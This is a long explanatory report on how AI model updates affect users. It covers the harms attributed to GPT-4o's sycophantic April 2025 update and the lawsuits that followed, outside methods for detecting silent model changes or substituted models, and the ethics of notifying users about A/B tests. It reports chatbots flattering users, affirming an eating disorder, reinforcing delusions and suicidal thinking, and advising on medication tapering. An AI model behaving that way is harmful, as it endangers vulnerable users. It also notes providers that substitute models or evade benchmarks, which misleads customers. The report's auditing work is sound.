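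| 29 April–7 August | GPT-4o, starting again from GG | Reports of people who spent many hours a day with a chatbot that agreed with them |
| After 7 August | GPT-5, with GPT-4o soon available to paying users | OpenAI's estimates of users showing signs of crisis |

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. HH cannot have started those conversations, because it was not released to the public until late April.

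HH gave dangerous answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how it wrote a user affirmations that celebrated hunger. The user was pretending to have an eating disorder to test the model, so the example shows a risk, but no actual injury. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not date any of the crises they describe to those five days.

The estimate of harm shows why the version OpenAI restored matters so much. If HH caused crises at twice GG's rate, its five days would have done as much harm as ten days of GG. But GPT-4o remained the default for another 100 days after the rollback, and if it stayed as harmful as GG throughout, it would have done ten times as much harm as HH. Comparing HH only with GG would leave out the harm done after the rollback.

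OpenAI's estimates amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. Neither figure measures harm caused by ChatGPT, since many people with psychosis would show signs of it in any long conversation. Some mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range doesn't measure how many people were harmed either.

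If OpenAI still has the conversations, it could produce much better evidence by applying the same grading to samples from before March 2025, from GG, from HH and from GPT-5, and comparing the rates. The April A/B test would be especially useful because it assigned users to HH at random. On the public evidence, GPT-4o's sycophancy probably made some people's crises worse over many months, but nobody can say how many, and there is very little evidence about injuries from HH alone.

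### The lawsuits in late 2026

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

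The lawsuits rely on familiar legal claims such as negligence and wrongful death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in the Raine case also argue ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

By August, the judge had approved a team of lawyers to lead the coordinated cases (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Four more private suits followed on 14 October, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose family says philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him life was suffering. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI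 responsible.

A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI tried to have the case stopped but failed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement.

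The lawsuits are unlikely to settle what the April update did. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the coordinated cases as concerning GPT-4o as a product, so a court could find the model defective without deciding whether version HH was worse than version GG. The cases could still produce useful evidence if OpenAI has to hand over internal comparisons of the two versions.

### What a rollback cannot undo

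Some harm continues after the faulty version has gone, though a provider can often reduce it:

- Advice that people have followed. In October 2026 a couple sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. After a rollback, a provider can search recent conversations for dangerous medical answers and warn the people who received them.
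- Agents' actions. Restoring the old model does not recall an email or a payment. A log of every action at least lets users find what they can still reverse.
- Leaked data. A company can replace a stolen password but not a medical history.
- Published text. The provider can delete its own copies, but search engines, screenshots and other models' training data may preserve the rest.
- Stored memories. If the faulty version saved a note that a user is a misunderstood genius, the restored version will read the same note. A provider that records which version wrote each memory can find these notes and offer to delete them.
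- Attachment. People who have come to depend on a model may suffer when it changes, even if the change makes them safer. They need notice and, in some cases, human support.
- Released weights. The provider can only publish a better version and explain why people should switch.

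## Detecting unannounced changes behind a stable model name

A provider knows which version of a model it is running, but its customers often see only a name. A business that has built software on the model must judge whether the name still refers to the same version, based on the provider's promises and the model's answers.

### What the names promise

A snapshot, unlike an alias, should always point to the same version, but providers differ in how firmly they promise this. Anthropic says that each updated version gets a new model ID, and since the 4.6 generation this has also applied to names without a date. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

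Aliases also differ in which models they point to and how soon they switch. Google's "latest" names can point to a stable, preview or experimental model, while the auto-updated aliases on Google Cloud point only to stable ones. The name "gemini-flash-latest" switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day Google released that model for general use, according to a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026). In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*, so customers who used them had only a few days to test the new version before the switch.

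A model's answers can change even if the provider keeps its promise not to change the weights. In 2025 Anthropic described snapshots with the same date as "identical across all platforms". That August, a routing fault at Anthropic affected a far larger share of requests on its own service than on Amazon's, so the same snapshot could give different results depending on where customers bought it. A new chip, compiler or compression method can also change the answers.

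The harness can also send work to another model. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code passed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expected, and that this was visible only in detailed logs.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of changing behaviour compared two dated snapshots. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. Some of GPT-4's results changed dramatically:

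| Task | March | June | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | The June version stopped writing out its reasoning |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | The June version put formatting marks around the code |
| The same code without the extra text | 52% | 70% | The code itself had improved |
| Answer questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% | The March version often broke the format that the search software required |
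| Give an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% | The June version usually declined |

The coding result shows how a change in format can look like a loss of ability. The June version wrote better programs, but software that ran its output directly would have failed far more often.

The result for prime numbers is harder to interpret. At first the researchers tested only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy appeared to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking. It concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost capability.

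Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the figures in the table. Always answering "composite" would score 50% on this set, and the March version beat that score while the June version did not. The critique had left out composites with a factor below 30, but many numbers in the revised study were divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version probably recognised these easy cases and guessed at the rest.

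GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of the survey questions between March and June. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the difference came from the update rather than random variation.

Customers could request both snapshots by name, so the study shows how much one version can differ from the next, not that either snapshot changed after its release.

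### Testing for silent changes from outside

To detect an unannounced change, an outsider has to compare the model's current answers with earlier ones, or with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works on ordinary text. The auditor sends 20 to 25 prompts to both sources, about ten times each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between sources A and B is:

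average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

If answers from A match one another at 30% of positions, answers from B match one another at 32%, and answers from A match those from B at 25%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces a distance at least this large.

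In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which customers call a model, that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave detectably different answers from the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a completely different model would. Gao's co-author Liang discloses that he co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. A detectable difference may not matter to a customer. On a coding test, the difference between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores.

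Some providers also return the probabilities of the leading candidates for each token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded these probabilities. Because the probabilities vary between requests, the method compares their averages. On small open models, the method could often detect a single step of further training.

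They then monitored 189 endpoints hourly in a study lasting more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They counted a change only if the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which should have excluded most false alarms, but they had no record of real changes to check against. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

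*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without token probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. Such a prompt sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the same token comes back every time. Even with a perfect tie, three requests return the same token by chance a quarter of the time, so the method combines results from five prompts.

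In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to another twice its size. In a wider search, at least 22% of endpoints had no usable prompts.

Customers of resellers may also want to know whether they are getting the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to pick from a short list, for example of numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the choices with a stored set from the official service. For the four models the researchers examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. This average covers 15 substitutes for each honest case, so a false-alarm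 rate of 5% would lower it by only 0.3 percentage points.

A reseller that adds its own system prompt may set off an alarm while serving the right model, so an alarm does not prove fraud. The test raised an alarm every time Miao and colleagues made large changes to GPT-6 Sol's instructions.

Passing a test does not prove that a provider is honest, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns in its tests of unofficial resellers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) discusses providers that randomly substitute another model or try to evade benchmarks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that is harder for a dishonest provider to recognise, but the auditor has to run the authentic model locally, which requires access to its weights.

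The table compares the main methods. The scores between 0.5 and 1 are the chance that a slightly altered model triggers a stronger signal than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yearly costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed algebra questions | Text answers | $332 a year | 0.88 | Depend on the chosen limit |
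| Model Equality Testing | Text answers and a trusted sample | $146 a year, or under $1 for one audit | 0.67 for small changes, a median of 77.4% for changes such as compression | 5% by design |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities, which 23% of endpoints returned | $0.14 a year | 0.92 | Unknown in live use |
| Tied tokens | Text answers at temperature zero | $2.20 a year | 0.90 | Unknown in live use |
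| Choices from a list | Text answers and a trusted endpoint | $0.003–0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct verdicts on full substitution | 5% by design, more if settings differ |

A 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable for a single audit, but an hourly test at that level would raise about 440 false alarms a year. None of these methods identifies the cause of a change, and only the algebra questions measure whether the answers got worse. A business could use one of the cheaper tests as an early warning, then run examples from its own work to find out whether a change matters.

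### A daily set of fixed prompts

Suppose a travel agency uses a model to turn customers' emails into booking forms. Every morning, it runs the model on the same 200 old emails, for which it knows the correct forms. If each email takes 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, this costs $1 a day at GPT-6 Sol's September 2026 price. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention a public project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

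Suppose the model always gets 160 of the forms right and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. The average score is then 180 out of 200, or 90%. Only the 40 uncertain forms cause variation, so the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 forms, or 1.6 percentage points. The agency can estimate the real figures by running the set daily for a month. Thirty runs in one afternoon would miss any difference between busy and quiet days.

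The agency then has to set a limit below which it raises an alarm. If an unchanged model would fall below the limit on 5% of days, the agency would get about 18 false alarms a year. A limit three standard deviations below the average, at 170 correct forms, reduces this to about one every two or three years.

The stricter limit also makes the test less sensitive. The score must fall by about 6 points, to 84%, for the agency to have an 80% chance of catching the drop on the first day. A fall of 3 points would set off the alarm on about 13% of days. Weekly averages vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the agency applies the same rule to them once a week, it has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 2.3 points, or about 2.5 if it has only a month of earlier results for comparison.

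When the alarm goes off, the agency should immediately run the set again and also run it on a second model. If the first model's score returns to normal, the drop was probably due to chance. If both models score badly, the fault is probably in the agency's own software.

The agency should score format and content separately, because a form with the right dates and an extra line of text needs a different repair from one with the wrong dates. The test will still miss faults that affect few requests. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began. A fault at that rate would affect one or two of the agency's 200 emails a day.

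### What user complaints can show

Users sometimes notice a real decline before the provider confirms it. In spring 2026 Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. According to InfoQ, Laurenzo found that the model was doing less research before editing code and reasoning less deeply. These symptoms closely fitted the three causes that Anthropic later identified, though Anthropic's report did not verify every claim Laurenzo made.

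This was much better evidence than an impression, because Laurenzo counted what the model had done in saved sessions. But the analysis could not rule out every explanation other than an update. For example, the work in those sessions might have become harder.

In 2023 many users were equally sure that GPT-4 had declined, and some believed OpenAI had weakened it to save money. OpenAI denied this, and nobody has confirmed the decline. People took the study by Chen and colleagues as proof, but Zaharia said the researchers were not suggesting deliberate weakening. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the flaws as the novelty wore off. He also complained about the lack of release notes, which made it hard for users to check their suspicions. The complaints about Codex in autumn 2025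 fall between these cases, since OpenAI found only small faults.

Expectations affect what people notice. Someone who has read that a model is getting worse will remember its next mistake as confirmation, when a month earlier the same mistake might have seemed like bad luck. With enough users, many will also have bad luck on any given day. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks and 100,000 people each give it ten tasks a day, about 3,300 of them will see it fail at least half their tasks on a given day, and about 100 will see this two days in a row. Those people are far more likely to post about the model than people who had an ordinary day.

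People also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it. If it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a user's share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate falls from 84% to 75% even though the model hasn't changed.

Random assignment in A/B tests can also give two people different versions under the same model name. One may correctly report a decline that the other cannot reproduce. When the test ends, the first person's model may improve again without any announcement.

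Complaints are therefore a good reason to run a test, but they seldom settle whether a model has changed. They are more convincing when many users report the same symptom starting on the same day, or when someone has saved an old prompt with its answers and can run it again. A single rerun proves little, so the person should run the prompt at least ten times and compare the results with several old answers.

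### What a dependent business can do

A business should request a snapshot by name in the software its customers use. It can point a separate test system at the alias and run the daily prompts there to see how the next version behaves before customers depend on it. But pinning a snapshot only postpones the change, since providers eventually retire old ones. Google may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, so a business that relies on one needs its tests ready beforehand.

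*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when to switch to a new model version. The business first writes measurable requirements for the model. It then groups its tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause, such as insecure code or a broken data format. If the new version misses the required score in any group, the business holds it back for review, even if its average score is high.

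The procedure is sensible, but Chishti and colleagues have barely tested it, and they call the work exploratory. They tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each three to five times by hand in the web interface, which does not show the exact version. They set the pass marks by intuition. Sonnet 4 once wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, which they took as a sign of a silent change in infrastructure. Chance could easily explain this, because a model that fails a task 20% of the time will still pass five runs in a row 33% of the time. They also cite the fall in runnable code from 52% to 10% as a change without a new version, although Chen and colleagues had compared two named snapshots.

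A business that adopts the procedure needs more runs than this. One of their examples requires a pass rate above 95%, and a business needs 59 passes without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases, with a record of the prompt and model versions used. If the business rewrites its prompt to suit the new model, it should rerun all of them, because a prompt change can make results worse. In the paper, adding some general rules to one small model's prompt cut its passes from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a test of answers with citations.

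The business should also read the cases where the two versions disagree. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of the changes corrected old mistakes, and others introduced new ones.

If the new version passes, the business can run its own canary, sending 5% of requests to the new snapshot and keeping the old one ready. It also needs a fallback for when the old snapshot disappears or its provider has a fault. An older snapshot from the same provider will probably need fewer changes to the prompt, but the same outage could affect both. A model from another company avoids this, though it needs its own prompt and tests.

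The travel agency could use its second model for this, since it already runs the daily emails through that model whenever an alarm goes off. The agency should decide in advance what score triggers the switch and who can order it, and make sure staff can still fill in the forms by hand.

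## Labelling previews and telling users they are in a test

A business can run the same prompts every morning to check whether a model has changed. Someone asking a chatbot for marriage advice can't, so they depend on the provider to tell them that the model is unfinished or that they are part of an experiment.

### What the labels promise

Labels such as "experimental" and "beta" mostly limit what the provider promises. In March 2025 Google described its experimental Gemini models as "not for production use" and reserved the right to replace one with another without notice. It also did not guarantee that an experimental model would become a stable one. Gemini 2.0 Pro apparently never did, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists it as released "as an experimental model only".

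OpenAI's service terms group alpha, beta, preview and early-access features together. OpenAI offers them "as is", does not promise to make them generally available, and excludes them from its commitment to protect business customers against certain legal claims. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that beta features may change or disappear.

Companies use the label "research preview" for releases of very different sizes. OpenAI used it when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and let anyone sign up, while Anthropic used it for its Chrome pilot with 1,000 volunteers.

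None of these labels commits a provider to finishing its safety tests before people get access, or to publishing the results. A more useful label would link to a list of completed and unfinished tests and give a date by which the provider will widen access, change the model or withdraw it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. It advertised the model as its most capable yet, and all users of its developer service had access to its experimental models. But Google did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model.

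*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes several relevant promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models, including the safety tests and their results. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks. On 2 April 2025, Google told the reporters that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

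On 16 April Google published a six-page model card and released a "Preview" version of the model, which the campaign group PauseAI considered essentially the same as the experimental one. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report, but only after the 2.5 series became generally available. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June, three months after the public first got the model.

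Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested that the card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had decided to withhold results until the model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The second explanation fits what Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Under such a rule, Google would not have to publish a report on a widely used model as long as it considered the model experimental.

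In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested each model. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes Google's reply that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in March.

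Google may well have done plenty of testing beforehand, but it had also promised to publish the results. The parliamentarians' definition of deployment is the right one for this purpose, because a model's risks depend on what it can do and who can use it, and labelling it "experimental" doesn't change either.

A company can also avoid a report by classifying the model differently. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because it was "not a frontier model", meaning that OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks.

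### When limited access counts as release

Laws now cover some of what these voluntary promises left open. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The table lists the duties of large developers, using the enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended text of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

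| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | All general-purpose models, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ operations |
| Published for everyone | A report on uses, limits and catastrophic risks, no later than deployment | The same | A summary of the training data, and under the code a summary of the risk report if needed |
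| Sent to the authorities | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and serious incidents within 15 days | The same summaries, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Under the code, a full risk report, normally before release |
| Access for testing | Exempt if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | The same | Testing before release is exempt, but not testing in real-world conditions |
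| Updates that trigger a new report | A "substantially modified" version | The same | Under the code, a change that undermines the earlier risk assessment |

The two American laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Neither sets a minimum number of users or a minimum duration, so a test on 1% of users could count. Both exempt access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, but neither specifies whether this means the provider's purpose or the user's. If it means the provider's, a company could describe almost any canary as an evaluation, whereas the other reading would probably not exempt a canary whose users just want help with everyday tasks such as a tax return.

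Consider three tests of a model large enough for these laws to cover:

- A 1% A/B test gives the new version to 100,000 of the hypothetical company's users, who came for ordinary help. The company should treat this as deployment in both states. In the EU, supplying a model for use in the course of business counts as making it available even if it is free, so the exemption for testing is unlikely to apply.
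- An opt-in alpha has a better claim to the American exemption, if the volunteers know they are testing and the company collects and uses their reports. The claim gets weaker if the alpha runs for months as a benefit of an expensive subscription. In the EU, volunteers who use the model for their own affairs are probably testing it in real-world conditions.
- An anonymous test on Arena also has a good claim in the United States, because visitors come there to compare models. It is weaker on OpenRouter, where developers use codenamed models for real work. If such a test counts as deployment, the provider has to publish a report with its own web address and the model's release date, which is hard to combine with a codename.

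Google would have had a weak claim to the SB 53 exemption for Gemini 2.5 Pro if the law had applied in March 2025. Of the three reasons it gave for experimental releases, only gathering feedback is a form of evaluation. The other two were to get updates to developers quickly and to "highlight the pace of innovation".

For most updates, the question is instead whether the new version is "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides this, so it largely writes its own test. A lightly retrained version of a covered model remains covered, because the law counts the original training as well as the new, but the developer may decide that the change is too small for a new report. Under the European code, providers should update the risk report before releasing a deliberate change that undermines it, and at least every six months for their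 most capable models.

Users might not have learned much about a change like OpenAI's April 2025 update even from a new report. The risk summaries that California and New York require cover catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, so they would not normally cover sycophancy. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish system cards and update them after substantial modifications, but the proposal also concentrates on serious risks.

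Rules that depend on a company's own framework can also lead to disputes about wording. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said the group had misinterpreted the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". A similar dispute could arise over "substantially modified", so a company's framework should give examples of updates that do and don't qualify.

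Some risks also arise before deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, because the break-in at Hugging Face had not triggered any disclosure rule.

### Whether users should know they are in an experiment

A company may owe the people in its tests more than these laws require. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to ChatGPT to be a subtle change, so it did not announce it.

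People who want notice argue that someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice has more at stake than someone who sees a differently coloured button. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a relationship. A user who knew that the chatbot's manner was under test could discount its praise or ask a friend instead. Accepting a long contract when opening an account is weak evidence that somebody has agreed to such a test. The EU's AI Act generally requires informed consent from people who take part in pre-release, real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. A general chatbot used for marriage advice does not normally count as high-risk.

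The opposing argument is that giving an untested change to everyone is also an experiment, and a less informative one. HH reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days, and nobody asked for their consent either. An A/B test exposes fewer people and keeps a control group, so the company is more likely to learn if the change does harm. If a company needs permission for a test but not for a launch, it has a reason to skip the test.

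Many people judge tests more harshly than launches. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants for *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions when they insert a tube into a large vein. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, and others that the director put them on a poster. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to doctors with the badge or the poster to find out which saved more lives. People often rated the test as less appropriate than either policy. The researchers found similar objections in other fields, including self-driving car design.

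Meyer and colleagues found no single cause that explained the objections. Some people may think a policy needs consent if it applies to half the population but not if it applies to everyone. Others may assume that experts already know what works.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *The minimum mean paradox* that the average ratings could mislead. Suppose five people rate the badge 5 and the poster 2, and another five do the reverse. Both policies average 3.5. If everyone rates the test as low as the policy they like less, the test averages 2, though nobody objects to random assignment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), a group that included Meyer, then had the same people rate both policies and the test. A substantial share still rated the test below the policy they liked less, so the paradox explains only some of the objections.

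These findings show that an objection to a test is not in itself good evidence that the test is wrong. Chatbot users may still need notice, because the argument holds only when both versions are acceptable on the evidence available. That was doubtful for OpenAI's HH update, which testers had already found too eager to please. The condition also isn't met when a company tests a version it expects to be worse for users but cheaper to run.

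A company should hold a test and a launch to the same standard. A change that is too risky to test on 1% of users without telling them is also too risky to release to all users unannounced.

### A workable notice policy

Asking for consent before every minor test would produce so many requests that people would stop reading them. The hypothetical company could instead give everyone general notice of testing, make it easy to opt out, and ask for explicit consent when a test involves new risks, as with an agent that can send emails.

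OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The company should do the same in its release notes when a test starts. It might announce that it will compare versions of the assistant with different styles during March, that some accounts will take part, and that it has found no increase in missing safety warnings. If it has found an increase, it should fix the fault before the test.

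Each account should show a code, not just an alias, that identifies the exact version it uses, including the prompt and settings. Users can then include the code in complaints, and two people with different experiences can check whether they had the same version. During a test, both groups should get new codes that do not reveal which version is older.

Users should be able to exclude their accounts from all optional tests with one setting, and the company should not remove features to punish people who use it. Leaving a test should return the user to the standard version at once. The company can't promise to keep that version forever, but it can give notice before withdrawing it.

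The company should exclude known minors from tests of personality or persuasion, along with people whose recent conversations suggest suicidal thoughts, psychosis or another crisis. Age checks and crisis detectors make mistakes, so some of these people will still be included in the tests. The company should give excluded people whichever version does better on safety tests. That may be the newer one, as when GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o.

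If the company then releases the update to everyone, these groups will be using a version that nobody has tried on people like them. Clinicians should first examine its answers to simulated and past conversations. The company can then release it to these groups last, with closer monitoring.

**Publication after the test.** Within a month of the end, the company should publish:

- the dates, the number of accounts and how it chose them
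- what differed between the versions
- the results for every measure it had chosen beforehand, including harms
- whether it released the new version, and why

It should send participants a short message with a link to these results, and publish them even if it abandons the update. If anyone received dangerous advice, it should warn them without waiting to send this message.

### Keeping the result reliable

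Telling users about a change can bias a test if only one group is told. Suppose the company tells people on the new version that their answers will be shorter. Some will watch for missing information and complain about answers they would otherwise have accepted. If this raises the thumbs-down rate from 2.0% to 2.1%, the difference is as large as the one the company designed its A/B test to detect, even if the new answers are just as good.

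Giving both groups the same general notice solves most of this problem. Users then know they may be in a comparison but not which version they have, so any extra suspicion should affect both groups about equally. Some users will still guess from the length of the answers. The company can estimate how common this is by asking a sample of each group which version they think they have.

Tests of flattery are the hardest case, because a detailed notice would change the behaviour under study. Someone who knows that the company is testing a warmer assistant may stop believing its compliments. The company can instead announce that the test concerns conversational style and explain the details afterwards. This is reasonable only if the test is short and the known risks are low, because a later explanation can't make up for exposing people to a harm the company already expected. The company must also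 tell participants afterwards which version they had, and should let them withdraw their conversations from further analysis.

Letting users opt out can also distort the comparison. If people leave during the test because they dislike the new version, and the company drops them from the analysis, that version's group will look more satisfied than it was. If people opt out before the company assigns the groups, the two groups remain comparable, though the results may not apply to those who opted out.

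The same error can hide the most serious harms. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users have a crisis on the old version and 20 in 100,000 on the new one, and the company moves each of them to a safer version as soon as it detects the crisis. Moving them is right, but if the company also removes them from the results, both groups will appear to have had no crises. The company should count everyone in the group to which it first assigned them, including people who left or whom it moved for their own safety.
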